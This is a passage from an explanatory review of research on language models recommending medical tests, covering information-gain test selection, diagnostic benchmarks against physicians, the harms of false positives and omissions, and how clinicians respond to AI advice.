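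ACTMED also did better with three test results than the model did with all of them. The researchers suggest that irrelevant results act as noise. Another likely reason is that the model's risk estimates rose as results came in. GPT-4o's average estimate for hepatitis was 21% after one test and 33% after all of them, and the average rose in every combination of dataset and model. It should have stayed roughly level, because results that raise the estimate and results that lower it should balance out across a whole group of patients. The rise pushes more patients without the disease over the cutoff, so more tests lead to more false alarms. In the diabetes dataset, GPT-4o gave women without the disease an average risk of 55%, which is above the cutoff.

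Accuracy is a poor guide for diabetes because about 35% of the women had the disease, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 65% of the time, almost as often as ACTMED. A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. By this measure, using all results was best for diabetes (0.815), and ACTMED (0.803) was slightly ahead of the unaided choice (0.783). For hepatitis, ACTMED had a clear lead over the unaided choice on this measure too (0.917 against 0.805). On the AgentClinic cases, the fixed set of three tests did best (0.838 against 0.791 for ACTMED).

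The hepatitis result is limited because the comparison group was healthy, whereas a doctor who orders liver tests is usually trying to tell hepatitis C from other liver problems.

The stopping rule reduced the number of tests with little loss of accuracy. At the highest setting of γ, GPT-4o used an average of 1.0 tests for kidney disease, 1.7 for diabetes and 2.3 for hepatitis. Accuracy fell by about two points for hepatitis, hardly changed for kidney disease and rose slightly for diabetes.

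Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students also reviewed ACTMED's choices. Each rated three decisions in each of 30 simulated work-ups, giving 450 ratings in total, and they judged 94.5% of the decisions reasonable. Several said that the method resembled their own reasoning. However, a reasonable test is not necessarily the best one, and the reviewers rated only ACTMED's choices, so there is no comparable figure for the unaided model.

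These results are out of date because the models are old. The comparison with unaided choice is probably the most outdated, since newer models and better training can improve unaided choice directly. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, trained a small model on 32,681 examples of step-by-step diagnosis. On one benchmark, the F1 score for its choice of tests rose from 0.45 to 0.56, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. Without this training, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.51 and an accuracy of 81%. Models that choose tests unaided still make characteristic mistakes, which the next section covers.

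### Simulated results that may be wrong

ACTMED's recommendation depends on simulated test results. Even if each result is plausible, the recommendation can be wrong if the results appear in the wrong proportions, because a test's expected gain depends on how often each result occurs. In the example above, test B comes back positive 21.5% of the time. If the model simulated positive and negative results equally often for both tests, B's expected gain would rise to 0.340 and A's only to 0.236, which would reverse the ranking. ACTMED's prompts may encourage this kind of error because they include instructions to simulate outliers and to assume that the patient may or may not have the disease. These instructions are meant to stop the model from repeatedly returning an average value.

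With ten draws per test, even a perfect simulator would by chance wrongly rank B as more informative than A about 23% of the time. More draws would reduce this error but require more calls to the model.

The probabilities the model assigns after each simulated result can also be inconsistent. In an illustrative example from Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, a patient has a 20% probability of kidney disease. A high creatinine level, a sign of poor kidney function, raises it to 65%, but a normal level also raises it, to 22%. If every possible result makes the disease more likely, the starting probability was too low.

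There is a subtler sign of the same problem in the experiments. The researchers also tried choosing tests by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. This is mathematically identical to the average KL divergence when the simulated probabilities average out to the starting probability, as they should. Yet on hepatitis, GPT-4o scored 83.9% with KL and 77.0% with entropy, so the simulated probabilities can't have averaged out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that such errors spread, because the software calculates the next test's expected gain from the model's beliefs after the previous test.

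Weaker models failed more visibly. BioMistral-7B simulated fractional numbers of pregnancies. Llama 70B often returned the same value in all ten draws, so averaging them added nothing. On hepatitis, it was nine points less accurate with ACTMED than with all the test results.

A later audit suggests that simulated laboratory results often carry too little diagnostic information. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) trained a statistical model to recognise diagnoses from real results, then tested it on simulated ones. Results simulated by prompted models kept 16% to 62% of the real results' above-chance diagnostic signal, while those from models trained for the purpose kept 70% to 84%. The simulators were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better. A simulator that blurs the difference between sick and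 healthy patients will understate what a test can reveal, probably more for some tests than for others.

BALAR, a system built by Echarghaoui and colleagues, deals with the inconsistency by having the model label each possible answer to a question as likely, neutral or unlikely under each hypothesis, instead of giving a probability. The program converts these labels to numbers using a fixed table and calculates the probabilities from them, so the probabilities are always consistent with each other, though the labels can still be wrong. Echarghaoui and colleagues report 30.5% higher accuracy than the baselines on a set of clinical cases where the system asks the patient questions instead of ordering tests.

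A model can also learn which tests to choose from real patients' results. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 hospital cases of four abdominal diseases. For each test in a patient's record, the researchers measured how much the result raised the probability a model assigned to the correct diagnosis. They then trained a second model to prefer the tests that raised it most. The trained system was more accurate than comparable methods and ordered fewer tests.

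Hospital records are biased because doctors decide who gets tested. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026), which develops a statistical method with prostate cancer as its example, notes that the presence of a test in a record carries information about the patient's risk. Accuracy measured on records also tends to be too high. Zhu and colleagues found that four models diagnosed 45.3% of cases from a history written at discharge, but only 25.4% from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew on arrival. The discharge history was written with hindsight, though some of the gap may come from symptoms that the patient reported at the time but that are missing from the reconstruction.

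### More than one possible disease

ACTMED answers a yes-or-no question about one disease, and the researchers suggest running it separately for each disease on the differential. Separate runs can miss the test that is most informative about the whole differential. Suppose four diseases are equally likely. Test X determines whether the patient has the first one, and test Y shows whether the disease is one of the first two or one of the last two. For the first disease alone, X has an expected information gain of 0.56 nats and Y only 0.22. For the whole differential, Y has the higher expected gain, 0.69 nats compared with 0.56 for X.

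The remedy is to compare whole distributions. For a list of diseases d, the divergence after a result becomes the sum of q(d) × ln(q(d) ÷ p(d)) over the list, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. BALAR does an equivalent calculation over many hypotheses at once. It can also add new hypotheses when its remaining questions look unlikely to resolve the uncertainty, which partly addresses the danger of never considering the right disease. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that if the answers are independent once the true state is known, picking one question at a time gains at least 63% of the information that the best fixed set of the same size would provide.

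In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the full calculation, which they consider too slow for live use, with a shortcut. A language model first builds a map that links each disease to its typical features, and each feature to the tests that can detect it. A test scores highly if it checks for features that belong to the leading diseases or that tell them apart. The software then divides this score by 1 + cost × invasiveness. Across two sets of 200 cases and three models, the share of successful diagnoses rose from 50–68% to 79–93%, while test costs fell by 20–54%. These gains are larger than ACTMED's, and cost had a real effect on which tests were chosen. However, a language model supplied the map and the ratings for cost and invasiveness, so a mistake in any of these would affect every patient.

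### Information that cannot change the treatment

Information gain counts any shift in probability, even one that makes no difference to the patient. In the earlier example of tests A and B, the patient has a 30% probability of disease. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the clinician would treat this patient now and would still do so after a negative result on test B, which lowers the probability only to 15%. ACTMED's formula nevertheless selects test B once cost is included. A negative result on test A would lower the probability to 5%, which is below the threshold, so test A could change the decision.

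If the treatment is dangerous and the threshold for giving it is 70%, test B becomes the useful one. A positive result on test A raises the probability of disease to only 66%, so A is useless even though it provides more information. A positive result on B raises the probability to 84%, which would justify treatment. If no treatment exists, both tests keep their full information scores, although neither can affect treatment.

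An alternative is to score each test by how much it should improve the decision. This requires figures for the benefits and harms of treatment, and it still relies on the model's probabilities. Evidence from outside medicine suggests that it won't always do better. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) compared the two ways of choosing diagnostic tests for faulty devices. When an AI supplied the starting probabilities, scoring by the effect on later work led to a total cost of 8,069, against 8,216 for information gain. When every hypothesis started out equally likely, information gain had a slightly lower total cost (7,920 against 7,978). Both methods did better without the AI's probabilities, so the quality of the probabilities mattered more than the choice of score.

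### Restricting the model to approved tests

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose restricting the model to clinically approved tests. To do this, a hospital would list the approved tests for each suspected condition, and the software would score only those. The list could come from regulators, who approve a test for a stated use, or from professional guidelines, which also advise when to do the test.

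Such a list would exclude tests the model has made up, and real tests used for a purpose nobody has validated. It would also shorten the calculation and sometimes make it unnecessary. The reviewers pointed out that protocols sometimes prescribe a particular test, such as PCR for COVID-19.

The researchers did not try this restriction, so ACTMED's accuracy with approved tests alone is unknown. A strict version would have ruled out much of what ACTMED did in their experiments. For diabetes, ACTMED with GPT-4o-mini tended to choose glucose, blood pressure and skin thickness, and only glucose is a test for diabetes. For hepatitis C, the dataset lacked the specialised tests needed to confirm the disease, and the liver function tests that ACTMED chose from can only suggest it. Some cheap, indirect tests may still be worth keeping on the list, because they can help show who needs the specialised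 one.

Some evidence suggests that models perform better when they follow accepted practice. *AD-CARE* (2026) describes a guideline-based system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that improved the accuracy of all eight language models tested with it, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rose from 68.6% to 78.7%. The system also gave the models specialised diagnostic tools, so the improvement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

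The main danger of an approved-test list is that it could leave out the test that would reveal an unsuspected disease. *STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly comparable experiment, which restricted models by type of evidence rather than by disease. Three copies of a model worked on 500 hospital cases, one limited to questions about the patient's history, one to laboratory tests and one to imaging. Together they scored 38.4%, compared with 35.5% for three unrestricted copies. Adding a fourth copy that worked independently and could order anything raised the score to 43.6%, compared with 38.3% for four unrestricted copies.

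A hospital could apply the same idea by combining the lists for every disease on the differential. The software could then suggest one test that isn't on those lists, clearly marked as such, which the clinician could accept or refuse.

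## Checking that a recommended test is worth doing

The main objection to having language models recommend tests is that they may be worse at choosing tests than at naming diseases, as Rao and colleagues' results suggested. A badly chosen test can also harm the patient, either directly or through treatment based on a misleading result.

### Choosing evidence before seeing it

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must choose evidence before knowing what that evidence shows. Ling split written cases into single facts, such as a symptom, an examination finding or a laboratory result. The model began with the patient's complaint and requested one piece of information at a time, and a program returned at most one fact per request. In the comparison condition, called hindsight, the same model read every fact in the case except the diagnosis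 and ranked the six most useful. The model then made a new diagnosis from the complaint plus either the requested facts or the top-ranked ones.

The main experiment covered 181 cases and used DeepSeek V3.2. (One passage in the paper names GPT-5.5, but according to the appendices GPT-5.5 only graded the answers.)

| Number of requests, or of facts picked in hindsight | Accuracy with requested facts | Accuracy with facts picked in hindsight |
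|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |

More requests narrowed the gap but did not close it. On the 140 cases with enough facts to continue, accuracy was 47.9% after twelve requests, compared with 77.1% in hindsight.

Across all six rounds, 58.7% of requests returned a new fact, 25.3% returned one the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. Three requests therefore yielded only 2.09 facts on average. But when Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, accuracy was still 63.0%. So roughly 10 points of the 40-point gap came from having fewer facts, and 30 from having less useful ones. In 64.6% of cases, none of the six requests returned the fact that the model ranked first in hindsight.

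The simulation was partly at fault because its program matched requests to facts by shared words, sometimes badly. In one case, a young man had torn a finger tendon when his finger caught in another player's jersey. The model requested a blood count and received a blood pressure reading. The program then found no match for a later question about fever and any injury, although the jersey was in the record. A real patient would probably have mentioned the jersey, but the model did not receive that information and diagnosed an infection.

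Ling tried to rule out this explanation by letting the model choose from a menu of 103 kinds of information. Accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with or without the menu, compared with 75.0% in hindsight. But the menu choices went through the same matching program, so the check is incomplete.

The design also favours hindsight. Ling started with 320 cases and kept only those that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record, so the recorded facts were already known to lead this model to the right answer. That helps any method that can see them all. Hindsight is an upper reference point that clinicians don't have either, since nobody can rank test results before ordering the tests. No physicians attempted the cases, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen better.

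Stronger models lost less accuracy. On 59 cases shared by four models, GPT-5.5 scored 47.5% after three requests and 66.1% in hindsight. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% and 62.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of 200 cases, questioning the patient in a more structured way raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 23.5% to 38.0%.

Better evidence fixed only some of the model's errors. Ling took 114 cases that the model had got wrong after three requests and added the missing fact that the model had ranked as most useful. This corrected 16.7% of the diagnoses, while adding some other unseen fact instead corrected 5.3%.

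### The same weakness in other experiments

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a smaller drop with a different simulator. They tested 15 models, most of them now old, on 468 cases in two forms. In one form the model read the whole case, and in the other it started from the chief complaint and had to request the history, examination and test results. Accuracy was 12.75 points lower on average when the models had to request the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

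Some of the diagnoses that remained correct were poorly supported. Zhan and colleagues checked whether each model had obtained the findings needed to justify its answer, and this measure fell by 24.36%, more than accuracy did. A clinician would find a poorly supported diagnosis hard to review because the record of the work-up would lack those findings.

In Hsu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 81% to 82% of cases correctly, but only 42% to 47% of the tests it recommended were on the reference list, and it omitted 40% to 44% of the tests on that list. Some of the extra tests may have been reasonable alternatives. Hsu and colleagues also describe models ordering tests with no clear connection to the diseases they had listed as possibilities, which is harder to justify.

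These experiments support the first half of the objection, but they compare a model's choice of evidence with its own performance on complete data. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know how its choices compare with a clinician's, because a model that is worse at choosing evidence than at interpreting complete data could still choose better than a clinician.

### Models and physicians choosing tests

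The best-known evidence in the models' favour is a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A model or physician read two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to diagnose. A separate language model held the case file and released findings only on request. The researchers priced each test from a US health system's published charges and added $300 per visit.

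They also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor maintains the differential diagnosis, a second picks tests that distinguish between the leading diseases, and a third looks for evidence against the most likely diagnosis. A fourth argues for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The MAI-DxO results below all use OpenAI's o3.

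| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked under difficult conditions. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the published answers were online. The journal also picks its cases for difficulty, so the physicians' 20% score doesn't show how often doctors are right about ordinary patients. The best physician reached 41%. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, but this does not explain their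 low score, since the models tended to do better on those than on the full set.

The costs are more informative about test choice. On its own, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. Under MAI-DxO with a budget, it was slightly more accurate and spent less than a third as much as before. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and confirmed the answer for $795. Over-ordering therefore depends at least partly on how people set the model up.

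MAI-DxO looks much better at gathering evidence than the models in Ling's experiment, partly because the set-ups differed. MAI-DxO could order up to three tests in a round, and a language model interpreted its requests. If the original case didn't include a test, that language model invented a plausible result, whereas Ling's program returned nothing.

Nori and colleagues point out the more serious limitation that none of the patients in their benchmark was healthy or had a harmless complaint. They therefore could not measure false positives, and an unnecessary test could cost money but never lead to the treatment of a healthy person.

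In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, which can have causes ranging from a strained muscle to a heart attack. Models received the triage record and the history, then bought tests at a stated price and got the patient's actual results. On a sample of 400 visits, the best of ten models was right about half the time. The models got the diagnosis seriously wrong in 24% to 45% of cases where the patient had a time-critical disease, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. Physicians did the same exercise, and Wu and colleagues report that newer models could exceed the physicians' accuracy while keeping costs down.

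All ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the largest had 109 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models might do better. The benchmark also had no results for tests the hospital had not done, so neither models nor physicians could benefit from ordering a test the original doctors had overlooked.

Radiologists' published guidelines on when to use scans offer another comparison. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on one-sentence patient descriptions. When they asked it to name a scan directly, it often chose badly. When they instead had it match the patient to one of 224 guideline topics and let ordinary software look up the scan, accuracy rose by at least 42% on each of five sets of cases, with fewer unnecessary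 scans and fewer missed ones.

Yao and colleagues then compared this method with the scans doctors had ordered for 117 emergency cases. An expert panel decided which scans were appropriate.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with guidelines | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 58.0% | 39.3% |
| Patients given an unnecessary scan | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Patients who needed a scan and got none | 3.4% | 6.0% |
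| Scans per patient | 1.83 | 1.41 |

Among the first three rows, only the difference in agreement was clearly more than chance. The model agreed with the panel more often, but it also recommended about 30% more scans. The measure of unnecessary scanning would not have included all of the excess, because it counted only patients who should have had no scan at all and left out unnecessary second scans in patients who did need one.

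Other evidence suggests that models tend to recommend more testing. In *DynamicDx* (2026), two raters who did not know where each list came from judged 34% to 36% of the tests chosen by a model unnecessary, compared with 26% to 31% for fixed checklists. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, doctors on a cancer panel observed that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, suggested PET-CT scans for multiple patients and never recommended palliative care, proposing further investigation instead.

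### How a test can harm a patient

Some harm comes from the test itself. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and a biopsy can cause bleeding or infection. Waiting for a result can also delay treatment, which matters most for unstable patients. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors could replace up to 30% of the scans ordered in emergency departments with something more appropriate.

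Acting on the result can cause further harm. A false positive can lead to more tests, or to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. Scans also produce incidental findings, which are real abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. A CT for a suspected blood clot may show a small lump in the lung that would never have caused trouble. Doctors who see it may feel obliged to repeat the scan for years or take a sample of the lump.

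Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them have the disease. The test detects 9 of the 10 people with the disease and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 without it. So 108 people test positive, and only one in twelve of them has the disease.

If all 108 then have a biopsy, and the biopsy seriously injures one person in a hundred, it will injure about one of them, who is probably healthy. A second test of the same accuracy, with independent errors, would be a gentler follow-up, but about 10 healthy people would still test positive twice, along with 8 who are ill.

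If doctors act on every positive result, they help 9 people and harm 99, which is worthwhile only if the benefit to each sick person is more than 11 times the harm to each healthy one. That could be true of a torn aorta, which is often fatal if missed, but it is unlikely for a slow-growing disease with a risky treatment.

The same test performs very differently in patients who are more likely to be ill.

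| People with the disease, per 1,000 | True positives | False positives | Cases missed | Chance that a positive result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |

If a model recommends this test for everyone with a vague symptom, most of the patients tested will be in the first row. More of them will be in the third row if the model recommends the test only after the history and examination have raised the probability.

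The risk of a false positive also grows with each added test. If a healthy person has seven tests, each with 95% specificity and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%. Seven tests is realistic for a difficult work-up, since the physicians in Microsoft's experiment ordered an average of 7.2 per case. The tendency to order a few tests too many can therefore matter even if each one looks defensible.

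### Tests that nobody orders

Ordering too few tests can be worse than ordering too many. In the example above, testing no one would spare 99 people a false alarm but leave all 10 sick people undiagnosed.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of medical consultations that counts harm from omissions as well as from bad advice, and includes doing nothing as a comparison. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports the benchmark's results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models scored higher for harm from omissions than for harm from their recommendations. Both benchmarks cover medical advice in general, so the figures include more than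 missing tests.

In *DynamicDx*, diagnoses were correct 58.3% of the time when the list of orders included a decisive test and 13.9% when it did not. Part of that difference may arise because some cases are easier both to investigate and to diagnose.

Pressure to save money could make omissions more common. In the chest pain benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score for its diagnoses and the lowest typical cost, $105 per patient, but it missed 30.2% of the time-critical diagnoses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a typical cost of $374 and missed 24.5%. A hospital that chose a model on accuracy and price alone would not have seen this difference, which amounts to about eight of 139 patients and may be due to chance.

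### Checking a single recommendation

A clinician can usually judge a recommended test without calculating anything. The following checks come from the threshold model and the errors described above.

1. **Is the result already available?** A quarter of the requests in Ling's experiment returned a fact the model already had. The test may also have been done at another hospital, where the model can't see it.
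2. **What will happen after a positive result, and after a negative one?** If the plan is the same either way, the test is not worth doing for this patient.
3. **How likely is the disease in this patient?** If it is very unlikely, most positive results will be false. If it is very likely, a negative result may be false reassurance.
4. **What would a false positive lead to?** A repeat blood test is a small price. Surgery is not.
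5. **Would a question, an examination or a safer test do as well?** Asking about hand sanitiser cost far less than an MRI.
6. **Can the patient wait?** If not, treatment may have to start before the result arrives, or without the test.
7. **Which dangerous disease would still be unexamined?** This is the only check that looks for a missing test.

The third check matters even when the software follows a guideline. Yao and colleagues kept a single entry for each topic to make their lookup work. Their entry for a suspected blood clot in the lung covers patients at high risk and recommends a scan. The full guideline advises against scanning patients at low or intermediate risk who have a negative result on a D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots. The software would recommend the scan for them too. A clinician who knew the D-dimer result could cancel the scan in seconds.

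### Whether a veto answers the objection

Supporters of the position can reply that a poor recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. A clinician can refuse an unnecessary scan before the patient has it, whereas a wrong diagnosis that takes effect without review may already have changed the treatment. This reply holds only if clinicians do refuse bad advice, which is a separate question.

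A clinician who carefully checks every test the model recommends can still miss an essential test that it left out. The benchmarks above suggest that omissions cause most of the serious harm. This is another reason for clinicians to keep their own list of dangerous diseases.

A clinician can reject a proposed diagnosis as easily as a proposed scan, so the power to refuse justifies reviewing both without favouring either task for the model. Taken alone, the results from Ling and from Hsu and colleagues favour having the clinician order the tests and the model suggest what they mean. Microsoft's results weaken that case, because a well-organised model chose tests more productively than generalists did, at least for patients with rare and serious diseases.

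The objection is a weak argument for autonomous diagnosis, because a model that diagnoses a new patient alone must either choose the tests itself, with the same weakness and nobody to stop it, or rely on tests someone else chose.

Yao and colleagues came closest to testing the reply directly. They asked 23 medical students and seven junior doctors to choose scans for 50 simulated emergency patients, at about one a minute, and showed each person the model's recommendation for half of the patients. The recommendations raised average accuracy from 15.8% to 25.0%. The rate of unnecessary scans rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But even with the recommendations, participants chose the wrong scan three times out of four, and most of them had not yet qualified as doctors.

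## Showing the recommendation to the clinician

In the scan-ordering experiment, most participants still chose the wrong scan after seeing the model's recommendation. In other trials, clinicians made the opposite mistake and followed a model's advice when it was wrong. The way software presents a recommendation can affect both kinds of error. Software designers have to decide whether clinicians give their own opinion before or after seeing the model's recommendation, whether to show one option or several, and whether to add reasons and probabilities.

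### A good model with little effect

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 study in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT, running GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored the whole response without knowing which group it came from.

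The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases themselves, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as one explanation for why the physicians gained so little from the model. The physicians had to write their own questions, and nine of the 25 with access had used a language model at most once before.

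GPT-4 is long out of date, but later research has not settled how much clinicians gain from using language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled two studies with composite scores for diagnosis or management and found an average gain of 4.9 percentage points. Their estimate for a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

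### Whether the clinician or the model goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same six vignettes and scoring with 70 physicians, but replaced the open-ended chat with a fixed procedure. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each analysed the case. The software then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise after seeing the model's analysis.

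| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with reference sources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then clinician | 85% |
| Model alone (90% in the abstract) | 87% |

Clinicians did better with either order than with reference sources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the model-first group scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant. This is the best evidence for showing the model's recommendation first, because choosing the next test falls in that part of the score.

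The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers. Those clinicians then looked at each case a second time, so some of their improvement may have come from reconsidering it. The trial had no group that reconsidered the cases without the model.

A review of 52 studies of medical AI, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Less experienced clinicians gained the most.

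The argument for letting the clinician go first is that an early suggestion can pull later judgments towards it. Everett and colleagues cite earlier research, including radiology studies, that found this effect. Going first also leaves a record of what the clinician would have done unaided, so a hospital can count how often the advice helped or did harm. In this trial, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the clinician-first cases and fell in 12.

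The model's opinion should also be independent, because the model tended to repeat the clinician's answers when it could see them. Software can keep the two opinions independent by generating the model's recommendation before giving the model the clinician's opinion, and hiding the recommendation until the clinician has answered.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should have prevailed. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured it in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers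 put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

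These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. But some of that loss is probably not automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get, and no group worked without advice to show how much that help mattered. The trial also can't show whether the training reduced the bias, since everyone had received it.

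Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Most real software would not go straight from a perfect run to a 30% error rate, but a hospital could see something similar if a model worked well on common cases and was then used on unusual ones.

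Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated good advice from bad more cleanly. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them the answers and cited sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and passes the relevant passages to a language model. The physicians could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

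In 219 of the 736 decisions, only the physician or only CORA was initially right. CORA was right in 171 of these, and physicians switched to its answer 110 times (64%). The physician was right in the other 48 and gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

If all errors are treated as equally serious, these rates give a rough idea of when showing advice does more harm than good. If physicians kept switching at the same rates, harmful changes would outnumber helpful ones once the physician rather than the model was right in more than about 64% of such disagreements. In this study, the physician was right in 22% of them. A specialist working with a weak model could be above 64%. Similarly, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists,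 and that biased output greatly reduced the gain.

A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, makes the general point that human oversight relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. This weakens the first reason for having models recommend tests instead of diagnosing alone, that a reviewing clinician can catch the model's errors.

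### One recommendation or several

Two randomized experiments from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that a ranked list is safer than a single answer because it reminds the clinician of alternatives.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without advice or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

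| Form of advice | Model's first diagnosis was correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Radiologists agreed when the model's first diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. The ranked list did worst, and radiologists who saw it agreed with wrong diagnoses far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diseases that aren't on it.

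The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the step-by-step advice was also right more often. On cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, radiologists given step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage (94.0% accuracy, against 95.8% with the list), although they still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The agreement rates also come from small and different sets of cases, since the first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases for the list and four for the step-by-step version.

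In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. Their software, which was not a language model, compared each patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The 228 US critical care physicians in the experiment saw either the best-rated treatment, the two or three best, or up to three to avoid. An expert panel had already rated every option.

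| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

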